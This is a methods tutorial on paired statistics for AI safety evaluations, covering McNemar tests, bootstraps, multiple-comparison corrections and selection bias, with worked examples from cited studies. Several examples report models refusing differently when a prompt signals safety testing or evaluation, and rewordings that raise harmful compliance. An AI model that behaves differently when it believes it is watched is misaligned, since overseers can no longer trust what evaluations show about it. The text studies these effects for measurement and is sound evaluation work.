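Gemma refuses harmful requests far more often in Kannada than in English, while both Qwen models refuse them less often. The bottom row averages these opposite effects, so on its own it suggests that translating a request into Kannada makes no difference. The paper warns about this averaging and reports each model separately.

Switching to rates would not have solved this problem, because any single average across the models would hide opposite changes in individual models. Without any note about monitoring or testing, the four models' average refusal rate was 75.1% in Kannada and 77.8% in English, but the rate rose 21 points for Gemma and fell 17 for Qwen3-32B.

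The effect of the safety-test note can also cancel out across prompts. On 200 benign prompts in Telugu, Qwen2.5-72B refused 11 only with the note and 11 only without it, so its refusal rate was 15.0% either way. Those 22 changes may have little to do with safety testing, since adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change a borderline response.

For Qwen3-32B in Bengali, 40 harmful prompts changed to refusal when the note was present and 2 changed the other way, a ratio of 20. The refusal rate rose from 70.4% to 89.4%, which gives an overall odds ratio of about 3.6. But the study took one response per prompt at temperature zero, where every prompt has a refusal rate of either 0 or 100%. The ratio of 20 therefore only compares the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction, and is not a factor by which the note multiplied any prompt's odds of refusal. McNemar's test is still valid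 at temperature zero if the prompts are a random sample of the kind being studied.

### Rare behaviours and empty cells

Alignment researchers often study rare behaviours. Most prompts then produce the behaviour in neither arm and contribute nothing to the conditional likelihood, so a test with hundreds of prompts may depend on only a few discordant ones.

Suppose the old model shows a behaviour on 6 of 500 prompts and the new model on none. The estimated odds ratio is 0/6, or zero, as though the intervention had made the behaviour impossible. Its logarithm is minus infinity, and the usual formula for the standard error divides by zero. With the counts reversed, the estimated odds ratio would be infinite. Zero and infinite estimates can arise from large effects as well as rare behaviours. In the Indic-language study, the safety-test note made Qwen3-32B refuse 50 harmful Kannada prompts that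 it didn't refuse without the note, and there were no prompts where the reverse happened. The ratio of discordant counts is therefore infinite, although the refusal rate rose by only 25.1 points.

*Exact methods* use the probability of the observed split to calculate estimates and intervals. If the true odds ratio is b, the probability that all six discordant outcomes come from the old model is [1/(1 + b)]⁶. This probability is 2.5% when b is 0.85, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.85. The data are consistent with a large or small reduction in the odds, but not with an increase. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* describes a single best guess called the median unbiased estimate, the value of b at which this probability is one half. Here it is 0.12.

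Six is also the smallest number of discordant prompts, all favoring the same model, that can reach significance with the exact version of McNemar's test (p = 0.03). Five give p = 0.06, no matter how many other prompts the models agreed on. With six discordant prompts, the next-smallest possible p-value is 0.22, so a test at the 5% level gives a false positive only 3% of the time. One remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.016 for six prompts and 0.03 for five. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* argues that the mid-p version and the ordinary large-sample test are both better than the exact one, contrary to IARC's advice for small counts. An evaluator should choose a version before seeing the data, because with counts this small the choice can determine whether the result is significant.

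*Penalised* methods pull extreme estimates back toward no effect. The best known is Firth's. Applied to the conditional likelihood, it amounts to adding one half to each discordant count, so the estimate becomes 0.5/6.5, or 0.08. For the counts of 15 and 45 in the main example, it changes the estimate only from 0.33 to 0.34. (This is not the fix that Breslow and Day reject, because the analyst adds one half only to the totals, not to every prompt's counts.)

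Firth's method has a drawback when the analyst also wants rates. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017) found that it makes the estimated effects less biased but pulls predicted probabilities toward one half, which raises them for a rare behaviour. In a penalised regression on all the responses, the new model's fitted rate would be 0.1% instead of zero, and the old model's 1.3% instead of 1.2%. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* deals with studies of rare diseases that calculate rate differences from such fitted probabilities. In a complete same-prompt test, the analyst can avoid the issue by calculating the difference from the raw counts.

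The average rate cannot have risen by more than the probability that only the new model shows the behaviour. If that happened on none of 500 randomly drawn prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts), and therefore that the intervention raised the average rate by less than 0.6 percentage points. This bound applies to the example with six discordant prompts and also to a test in which neither model ever showed the behaviour, where the odds ratio cannot be estimated.

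How reassuring this bound is depends on the behaviour. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still give up to 6,000 more bad responses each day than before. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts.

### Odds ratios or differences in rates

The same 500 prompts give four summaries of the effect:

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
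| **Change in rate** | −6 points | How many fewer responses in a hundred show the behaviour? |
| **Ratio of rates** | 0.71 | How many responses with the behaviour remain for each one before? |
| **Overall odds ratio** | 0.66 | How do the odds compare across the whole set of prompts? |
| **Within-prompt odds ratio** | 0.33 | By what factor do the odds change on a given prompt? |

The behaviour became 29% less common, but a reader who sees that the intervention "cut the odds by two thirds" may well think the behaviour became two thirds less common.

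Kartsonaki and Cox favour differences in rates because a difference translates directly into a number of people affected, or here a number of responses. A difference also takes account of the prompts on which the models agree. Sixty discordant prompts that split 45 to 15 give an odds ratio of 0.33 whether the test has 500 prompts or 50,000, but the rate falls by 6 percentage points with 500 prompts and by only 0.06 points with 50,000. The size of that fall matters when deciding whether an intervention is worthwhile.

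Odds ratios are more useful than percentage-point differences when rates are near 0% or 100%. A fall from 1% to 0.1% and a fall from 50% to 49.1% are both 0.9 points, so they prevent the same number of bad responses. But the first intervention has removed nine tenths of the behaviour and the second almost none of it, which matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a method works. Kartsonaki and Cox suggest choosing the measure that stays more stable across sets of data, which may favour odds ratios. They add that the choice is unlikely to matter much for a single set of data if all the rates lie between about 20% and 80%.

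Percentage-point changes and overall odds ratios can give different impressions of where an intervention works best. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the safety-test note raised Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts from 71.9% to 87.9% in English and from 93.0% to 98.0% in Kannada. The percentage-point increase is three times as large in English, but the overall odds ratio is larger in Kannada (3.7 against 2.9) because the note eliminated most of the few compliant responses there. For Sarvam-M, the note raised refusal by about 11 points on harmful prompts and 4 on benign ones, which suggests that it acted mainly on harmful requests. The odds ratios are closer, at 2.35 and 2.03, and the paper relies on them when it describes Sarvam-M's reaction as generalized caution.

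In alignment evaluations, the difference in rates is usually the better main result, because evaluators normally want to know the average change over a population of prompts. It also doesn't require assuming that the odds ratio is the same for every prompt or that responses within a prompt are independent. The within-prompt odds ratio is worth reporting alongside it when baseline rates vary widely or the behaviour is rare. CONSORT asks trials with yes-or-no outcomes to report both an absolute and a relative effect. A presentation on drug trials from EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, recommends that authors specify which odds ratio they mean, and gives an example where the conditional one is 8.0 and the overall one is 4.8. Readers can calculate every measure discussed here from the four counts of the paired table when there is one response per arm,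 but they need the counts for each prompt when there are repeat samples.

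## How should the paired bootstrap be run, and when does it fail?

The standard errors for differences in rates came from formulas for averages. The *paired bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty by simulation, so it also works for scores that have no convenient formula. The 500 prompts stand in for the population they came from, and a computer draws new test sets from them:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
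2. Take both arms' responses to every prompt drawn.
3. Recompute the difference between the arms.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

In the 500-prompt table, the old model alone showed the behaviour on 45 prompts, and the new model alone showed it on 15. One resample might contain 51 draws of the first kind and 13 of the second, giving a difference of −7.6 points. Another might contain 40 and 17, giving −4.6 points. Over many resamples, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the interval runs from about −9 to −3, the same as with the formula. Step 2 matters because drawing prompts separately for each arm would give the unpaired standard error of 2.4 points.

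For a difference in rates, then, the bootstrap adds nothing to the formula. It is more useful for a statistic like the ratio of the two rates, which was 0.71. The evaluator computes the ratio in each resample, and the resulting interval is about 0.60 to 0.85.

### A score without a formula

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described the paired bootstrap for comparing BLEU scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. The usual standard error doesn't apply because BLEU is computed over a whole test set and isn't an average of sentence scores.

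Koehn checked the paired bootstrap against a test set of 30,000 sentences, large enough to treat its result as the truth. On that set, a Spanish–English system beat a Danish–English one by 2.0 BLEU points. Koehn took 100 samples of 300 sentences each and ran the paired bootstrap on every one. The Spanish system was significantly better in 65 samples and the Danish system in none. For two systems 0.5 points apart, 12 conclusions were correct and one was wrong. Wrong conclusions were more common with samples of 100 sentences, which Koehn thought might be too few for a test set.

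Some alignment evaluations use scores whose denominator changes from resample to resample, such as the share of unsafe answers among responses that contain an answer. The bootstrap is unreliable for a maximum, such as the highest rate over 20 wordings of a request, because noise in the resamples tends to push the maximum up.

### What to resample

Koehn also found that BLEU varied from 21% to 37% between blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27% to 31% between samples of 300 sentences spread across the corpus. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and a style, so 300 consecutive sentences contain less information than 300 scattered ones. A bootstrap that draws single sentences from one block does not account for this similarity.

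The evaluator should therefore resample the units that were selected independently, and keep everything that belongs to a unit together. With repeat samples, the unit is the prompt. The planning example for the 500 prompts assumed a variance of 0.0264 from prompts and 0.09 from responses. With those figures, different ways of resampling give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| What the evaluator resamples | 10 responses per arm | 100 responses per arm |
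|---|---|---|
| **Whole prompts** | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| **Single pairs of responses** | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| **Single responses, separately for each arm** | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| **Prompts, then responses within each prompt** | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Whole prompts give the right answer for a wider population of prompts. Resampling single pairs treats 5,000 pairs of responses as though they came from 5,000 prompts, and the error grows with every extra response. Resampling each arm's responses separately looks almost right with ten responses, but only because two mistakes offset each other: it ignores the pairing, which inflates the standard error, and the repeats, which deflates it. Adding a second stage within prompts counts the response noise twice, since each prompt's average already contains it. (If the 500 prompts are the whole population of interest, the evaluator should keep them all and resample only the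 responses within each.)

The unit is larger than a prompt when several prompts share a template, a source or a scenario. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the effect on the variance:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation of paired differences within a group

Suppose the 500 prompts were 100 scenarios in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error would rise from 1.5 points to 2.3, and the interval for the six-point fall would widen to between 1.6 and 10.4 points. When groups are large, even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the variance. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject, so a correlation of 0.01 within subjects would multiply the variance by nearly ten. *Resolution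 Diagnostics* found that, after allowing for grouping by subject, three comparisons between neighbouring models in its top ten needed more questions than the test has.

Whether subjects should count as groups depends on which subjects the claim covers. If the 14 subjects are a sample from a larger set, the evaluator should resample subjects. If they are the only subjects of interest, the evaluator should keep all 14 and resample questions within each.

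Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons often widens the intervals only modestly. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked models' research ideas using 1,200 pairwise comparisons, in 200 groups of six that shared the same background literature. Resampling by group widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The choice mattered more in *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of steering language models. For each of six pairs of datasets, it ran ten trials with each of three random seeds. All six intervals excluded zero when it resampled single trials, but only three did when it resampled seeds.

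Three groups are too few for a bootstrap, as *Commutator Memory* acknowledges. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest group drawn three times. The evaluator discards only 2.5% of resamples at each end, so for a simple average the interval runs from the lowest group's result to the highest. If there were no effect, all three results would fall on the same side of zero about a quarter of the time, so a supposed 95% interval would exclude zero that often.

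*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used prompts built from only three or four sentence templates. It resampled templates and then items within them, but also reported item-level intervals because the stricter template-level intervals were unreliable with so few templates. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resampled 53 groups and then the cases within each, and notes that this two-level resampling doesn't fully account for cases shared by several groups.

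### Permutation tests and their null hypotheses

A bootstrap interval shows which effects are compatible with the data. A *sign-flip permutation test* tests the hypothesis that the intervention does nothing. Under that hypothesis, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so swapping the two scores on any prompt, which reverses the sign of their difference, would produce an equally likely data set. The evaluator swaps the scores on each prompt with probability 1/2, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one.

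The evaluator should count the real data as one of the arrangements so that the p-value is never zero. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares models with people on a test of belief revision, used 99,999 random arrangements and calculated p as (b + 1)/100,000, where b is the number of arrangements with a result at least as extreme as the real one. It swapped all the scores from each story together because items from the same story are related. *IBBench-Light* (2026) has only 12 base tasks with 12 variants each, so it could try all 4,096 ways of swapping whole tasks.

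When each arm has one yes-or-no response per prompt, the sign-flip test is the exact McNemar test. For the 45-to-15 split, it gives p = 0.00013.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, offers the sign-flip test, McNemar's test and a bootstrap test that first shifts the paired differences so that their average is zero. They have different null hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Validity |
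|---|---|---|
| **Sign-flip** | The two arms' scores on a prompt are interchangeable | Exact for any number of prompts |
| **Exact McNemar** | A discordant prompt is equally likely to go either way | Exact for any number of prompts |
| **Shifted bootstrap** | The average difference is zero | Approximate, needs many prompts |

For single yes-or-no responses to randomly drawn prompts, all three hypotheses amount to an average effect of zero. With graded scores, one can be true while another is false. Suppose an intervention raises a harmfulness score by 1 on nine tenths of prompts and lowers it by 9 on the rest, so the average effect is zero. In a test with ten prompts, there is a 35% chance that all ten differences are +1, in which case the sign-flip test gives p = 0.002. Rejecting the hypothesis that the arms are interchangeable would be correct, but an evaluator who concluded that the average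 score had risen would be wrong. The bootstrap does no better, because every resample averages +1.

Such cases are unusual with hundreds of prompts. According to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), the paired bootstrap and a randomization test appear to lead to the same conclusions in machine translation.

### The audit of reasoning-tuned models

In an audit from November 2026, the bootstrap and McNemar's test disagreed on real data. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, asked whether models become less safe when they reason before answering. Their best-controlled comparison uses Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so the weights are the same in both conditions.

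Each arm gave one response, at temperature zero, to 1,636 harmful requests, of which 1,200 came from a public test set called AILuminate and 436 from another called SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help with the request. Latif and colleagues then resampled prompts 20,000 times within each test set and also ran the exact McNemar test. These are the rates of unsafe final answers:

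| Parameters | Thinking off | Thinking on | Paired difference (points) | 95% bootstrap interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion** | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.16 | 3.86 to 8.40 | <0.001 |
| **1.7 billion** | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.24 | 7.08 to 11.39 | <0.001 |
| **4 billion** | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.18 | 1.50 to 4.86 | <0.001 |
| **8 billion** | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.72 | 0.06 to 3.44 | 0.0535 |

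(The paired differences use only prompts that both modes answered, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the rates.)

For the largest model, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is above 0.05. The published figures imply that about 112 prompts got an unsafe answer only with thinking on and about 84 only with it off. McNemar's statistic is then 28²/196 = 4.0, which gives p = 0.046 without the continuity correction and 0.054 with it. The mid-p version also gives about 0.046. The disagreement therefore arises because the exact test is conservative with whole-number counts, and resampling contributes little. The evidence is borderline by either method. Latif and colleagues report both results and call the difference not significant.

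They also counted a response as unsafe if either the visible reasoning or the final answer gave harmful help. By this measure, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, with p below 10⁻⁷ at every size. But responses with thinking off have no visible reasoning to judge, so they have one fewer way to be counted as unsafe.

The audit also compared two versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model with separate Instruct and Think branches. The final Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests and 15.3% of the AILuminate ones, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the final Instruct model. The paired differences were 3.7 percentage points (p = 0.009) and 5.6 percentage points (p < 0.001). The branches had different training data and objectives, so the differences may not come from reasoning. More training didn't always make OLMo safer, since the first Instruct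 stage gave unsafe answers less often than the final one (3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate).

Among nine other models, three commercial ones gave unsafe answers to 2.5–5.5% of requests, three small open models without reasoning to 5.7–21.8%, and two small reasoning models to more than half. The wording of requests had a large effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings, as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge.

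The second half of the study tried to make a reasoning model safer. It started from VibeThinker-3B and used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a model's weights and moves toward those that score well. Latif and colleagues added a pull back toward the original weights and a safety prompt that was present only during training, and called the combination ESPG. They compared it with the same method without the pull, and with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Each model gave eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests, and the bootstrap resampled requests while keeping all the responses from every model together:

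| Model | Unsafe responses | Change from original (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 15.4% | | |
| **ESPG** | 9.9% | −5.5 | −7.6 to −3.5 |
| **Without the pull** | 13.8% | −1.7 | −3.9 to +0.4 |
| **GRPO** | 15.2% | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.6 |

Comparing ESPG directly with the version without the pull gives a difference of −3.8 points, with an interval from −6.1 to −1.6. ESPG solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, one fewer than the original model, while GRPO solved 176. GRPO used different training prompts and a different budget, so its poor result may not be due to the method. Each method was also trained only once, and the bootstrap cannot measure variation between training runs.

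The repeats were necessary. When Latif and colleagues first evaluated the same models twice, with one response per request at temperature zero, GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. At most one response in 100 was identical between the two evaluations, probably because tiny numerical differences changed a token partway through.

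### Too few prompts

A bootstrap resample can contain only results already observed. Suppose a test has 20 prompts. On four, the old model shows the behaviour and the new one avoids it, and the models agree on the other 16. No resample can show an increase in the behaviour, and only about 1% show no change, so the bootstrap interval runs from −40 to −5 points. But four differences in the same direction are weak evidence. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125, and even the less conservative mid-p version gives 0.06.

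*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated many small evaluations and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true value. On paired yes-or-no data, no version of the bootstrap produced intervals that contained it 95% of the time, even with 100 prompts. A smoothed bootstrap, which adds noise to the resampled scores, did reach 95% for graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and recommends the Bonett-Price interval for differences in rates and the mid-p McNemar test for p-values.

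Bonett and Price add one to each discordant count and two to the number of prompts, then apply the ordinary formula. In the 20-prompt example, the counts become 5 and 1 out of 22, and the interval runs from −39 to +2 points, which includes zero. With 500 prompts, the additions barely change the interval.

Bayesian methods are another option for small tests. They combine the data with a prior distribution over the possible rates, so outcomes that haven't occurred keep some probability. Bowyer and colleagues proposed one for paired yes-or-no evaluations in 2025. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. The Bayesian method's performance worsened on tests with more than about 125 items.

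*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a simpler kind of prior, the Dirichlet distribution, whose results have an exact formula. In the 20-prompt example, each prompt has three possible outcomes: only the old model shows the behaviour, only the new one does, or they agree. If all combinations of probabilities for these outcomes are equally plausible beforehand, the data give a 97% probability that the average rate fell. A sceptical prior would lower that figure. *Don't Pass@k* also advises declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, which is a poor rule for paired data. In the 500-prompt table, the 95% intervals overlap (17.4% to 24.6% for the old model and 11.9% to 18.1% for the new one), even though the paired difference is 3.9 standard errors from zero.

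The bootstrap can also be too cautious. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful compliance, an ordinary regression gave p = 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave p = 0.18. Harmful responses were so rare that some resamples contained almost none, which made their standard errors unstable. The study relies on the regression result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. But the regression's p-value also assumes more than 20 independent items, so the evidence is weaker than 0.025 suggests.

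In the extreme case, all the paired differences are equal and the bootstrap interval has no width. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied a steering method, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. For each of 20 questions, they generated two pairs of responses, with one response in each pair using the method's fitted matrix and the other omitting it. In the hallucination test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 35 pairs had usable scores, and all 35 differences were zero. Every resample therefore gave zero, as did both ends of the interval.

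Razdan and Balamurugan point out that this does not establish that the two versions behave equivalently. The 35 pairs came from at most 20 questions. If the versions differed on 14% of all such questions, a sample of 20 would still show no difference about 5% of the time. Seven intervals for coherence also had zero width because the judge gave every response the top score of 100, so its scores could not reveal a small change.

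### Many behaviours at once

If an intervention changes none of 20 unrelated behaviours, an evaluator who tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Latif and colleagues made six comparisons of final answers, so the threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The OLMo difference on SORRY-Bench (p = 0.0090) just misses that threshold.

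Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the audit, the four smallest p-values pass easily. The OLMo result is fifth and passes its threshold of 0.05/2. The result for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fails under either correction.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every test the evaluator ran, including unreported ones. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question test, and applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The analysis had to be unpaired because answers to individual questions weren't available, and a paired one might have found more differences.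 The five significant gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 × 0.0001, and 0.0001 looks like the smallest p-value the permutation test could produce. Corrected tests need more resamples than single tests because the correction multiplies this minimum.

Bonferroni and Holm corrections are stricter than necessary when behaviours overlap, as flattery and excessive agreement do. The Romano–Wolf method uses the bootstrap to account for the overlap. In each resample of prompts, the analyst calculates how many standard errors each behaviour's change lies from its original estimate, and records the largest deviation. A behaviour's observed change is significant if its size, also in standard errors, exceeds the 95th percentile of these largest deviations. The analyst then sets aside the significant behaviours and repeats the procedure on the rest. Arawjo recommends the method for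 tests with at least 30 items.

These methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, which is often more suitable for a broad search for side effects when the findings will be retested. An evaluator interested mainly in one behaviour can also name it before the test and treat the others as exploratory.

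### Claims of no change

Developers often want to show that an intervention did not change a behaviour. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will usually produce one. In the study by Razdan and Balamurugan, all 12 intervals for the steered traits included zero, but some were wide. On a 100-point scale, one ran from −13 to +2 and another from −9 to +13.

An *equivalence test* requires a margin, the largest change that is too small to matter. The evaluator chooses the margin before seeing the results and claims equivalence only if the 90% interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large rise and one against a large fall. If only an increase would be a problem, for example when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper, only the upper limit has to be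 below the margin.

Small margins need many prompts. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes about

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the paired differences/margin²

With the variance of 0.1164 from the 500-prompt table, this comes to about 1,100 prompts for a margin of three points and 10,000 for a margin of one point.

The GRPO result in the audit would have met a two-point margin, since even its 95% interval ran from −1.9 to +1.6. But that average combines a fall of 1.3 points on AILuminate with a rise of 0.9 on SORRY-Bench, and the separate intervals extend to −3.5 and +3.9. Latif and colleagues therefore warn against reading the average as evidence that the model's behaviour was unchanged. To claim that no kind of request was affected, a developer needs a margin and enough prompts for each kind.

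## What can still bias the result when the prompts are identical?

Confidence intervals and equivalence tests account for random variation, but they assume that the two models' scores are comparable, which identical prompts don't guarantee. More data won't remove the bias that can arise when some responses are never scored, when prompts are selected based on one model's failures, or when the judge makes different mistakes on the two models' responses.

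### Responses that drop out

Suppose the old model answers all of 100 prompts and misbehaves on 30. The new model refuses 30 prompts and misbehaves on 10 of the 70 it answers:

| | New model refuses | New model misbehaves | New model answers acceptably | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model misbehaves** | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| **Old model answers acceptably** | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

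An evaluator who discards refusals and calculates each model's rate among its own answers will report a fall from 30% to 14%. But on the 70 prompts that both models answered, each misbehaved on the same 10. The two rates differ because they cover different sets of prompts. The old model's rate includes 30 prompts that the new model refused, and the old model misbehaved on 20 of them.

Dropping the 30 prompts from both arms makes the prompts match again, but it limits the comparison to the 70 prompts that the new model answers, a set determined by the intervention. A second intervention would leave a different set, so the two results would not be comparable. Reporting "no change" also leaves out that the new model gives 20 fewer bad responses and 10 fewer acceptable ones per hundred prompts.

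Medical researchers call this problem truncation by death. In the example from *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, a trial measures patients' quality of life after a year, and patients who have died have no score. If the treatment keeps frail patients alive, the survivors in the treated arm will be frailer than those in the other arm. One solution is to estimate the effect only among patients who would survive under either treatment, as *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry* does for feeding tubes. Researchers can't identify these patients, because each patient receives only one treatment. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that such an estimate applies to an unknown group and depends on assumptions that no real experiment could refute.

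An evaluator can see how both models respond to every prompt, but the 70 prompts that both answered are equivalent to those survivors only if refusal is a fixed property of the prompt. Suppose instead that all 100 prompts were alike. On each one, the old model misbehaves 30% of the time, while the new model refuses 30% of the time, misbehaves 10% and answers acceptably 60%. The expected totals for each model are the same as before, but among pairs in which both models answered, the old model would now misbehave in 30% and the new one in 14%. Keeping only those pairs would therefore show a fall of 16 points here and no change in the earlier case. Sampling each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two cases by showing whether refusals cluster on particular prompts, but it cannot show what the new model would have written if it had not refused.

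### Keeping every prompt in the count

The simplest remedy is to keep all 100 prompts and count refusal as an outcome of its own:

| Outcome | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaves** | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| **Refuses** | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| **Answers acceptably** | 70 | 60 | −10 |

A developer can now see the trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on the 10 prompts that the old model answered acceptably and the new one refused.

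An evaluator who wants the rate on a subset of prompts should choose the subset by something the intervention cannot affect, such as the prompt's topic or a person's earlier judgment of whether it should be answered.

Timeouts, truncated responses and unreadable verdicts differ from refusals because the outcome exists but is unknown. The evaluator can therefore calculate bounds on the effect. If the 30 refusals had been failed calls, the new model's rate would lie between 10% (none of the missing responses bad) and 40% (all of them bad), so the effect would lie between −20 and +10 points. The width of this range is the share of responses missing from one arm plus the share missing from the other. In the 500-prompt example, losing 15 responses from each arm would make the range six points wide, as large as the effect. It is usually easier to repeat the failed calls.

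Judges can also fail to score some responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, found that one judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from scoring misaligned responses. An arm that produced more of these responses would have more of its worst results left out and would look better than it was.

### The tool-admission study

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) faced a large selection effect of this kind in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that directly assists with the harmful task. Each model first decided whether to fetch the page, which they call admitting the request, and then wrote its answer. Translating the requests out of English raised the average admission rate from 46.9% to 67.4%.

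A harm rate among admitted requests therefore covers different requests in each language. Here is what happened with one of the smaller models, Qwen-2.5-14B:

| | English | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests admitted** | 119 of 296 (40%) | 244 of 296 (82%) |
| **Harmful answers, as a share of admitted requests** | 77% | 69% |
| **Harmful answers, as a share of all requests** | 31% | 57% |

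The model is safer in Haitian Creole according to the middle row, but according to the bottom row it gives nearly twice as many harmful answers, 169 instead of 92.

The pattern also appears in the average for the four smallest open-weight models. Harm was 11.1 points lower in Haitian Creole than in English among requests that a model admitted in both languages, but 7.3 points higher as a share of all requests. The two measures agreed for four commercial models, whose harmful answers rose from 17.7% of all requests in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

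Nawal and colleagues also fixed the set of requests in advance to those that each model had admitted in English. On that set, harm in the commercial models rose from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9%, so the change in which requests they admitted probably doesn't explain the increase. The set can still vary somewhat because a request also needs an admitted and scored answer in the other language. Between 81% and 96% of requests had one, depending on the language and group of models.

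Another experiment kept the request in English and told the models to answer in either English or the language of the page. The instruction came before the decision to fetch, so it could affect both that decision and the answer. Among all scored answers from the commercial models, requiring the page's language raised harm from 43.5% to 57.4%. Among the 1,448 pairs that a model admitted under both instructions, harm rose only from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nawal and colleagues warn that this second comparison depends on a decision the models made after the instruction.

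The models also admitted fewer requests when they had to answer in the page's language. Across the same 4,736 combinations of model, request and language, the published rates and counts imply about 830 harmful answers when English was required and 920 when the page's language was required, a rise of about two points. The same experiment therefore gives an increase of 14, 7 or 2 points, depending on the denominator. If the models had received the language instruction only after fetching the page, it could not have influenced admission, and the experiment would have isolated its effect on the answers.

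Counting refusals also requires identifying which responses are real refusals. When the four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit classed only 40.0% of their non-harmful answers as real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals and 79.2% fell into the second group. No human checked the audit's labels, but so many non-harmful answers were not refusals that a low harm rate is poor evidence of good alignment in these languages.

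### Prompts that the old model failed on

Developers often collect prompts on which a model has failed and use them to test the next version. Choosing prompts this way favours the new version even if both versions receive every prompt.

Suppose there are 2,000 prompts of two kinds. The evaluator takes one response to each from the old model and keeps the prompts on which it misbehaved:

| | Prompts | Old model's rate | New model's rate | Prompts kept |
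|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests about health** | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 500 |
| **Requests about money** | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| **All** | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 600 |

The intervention has moved the behaviour from one topic to the other without changing its average rate. The old model's recorded rate on the 600 kept prompts is 100%, because only prompts on which it misbehaved were kept. The new model will misbehave on about 0.1 × 500 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 of them, or 17%. The evaluator therefore measures a fall of 83 points, although the true average effect is zero.

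Most of this fall is *regression to the mean*. The old model had a 50% chance of misbehaving on each health prompt, and the evaluator kept only the prompts on which it misbehaved. If the old model answered the 600 prompts again, it would misbehave on about 0.5 × 500 + 0.1 × 100 = 260, or 43%. Comparing the old model with itself would therefore show a 57-point improvement.

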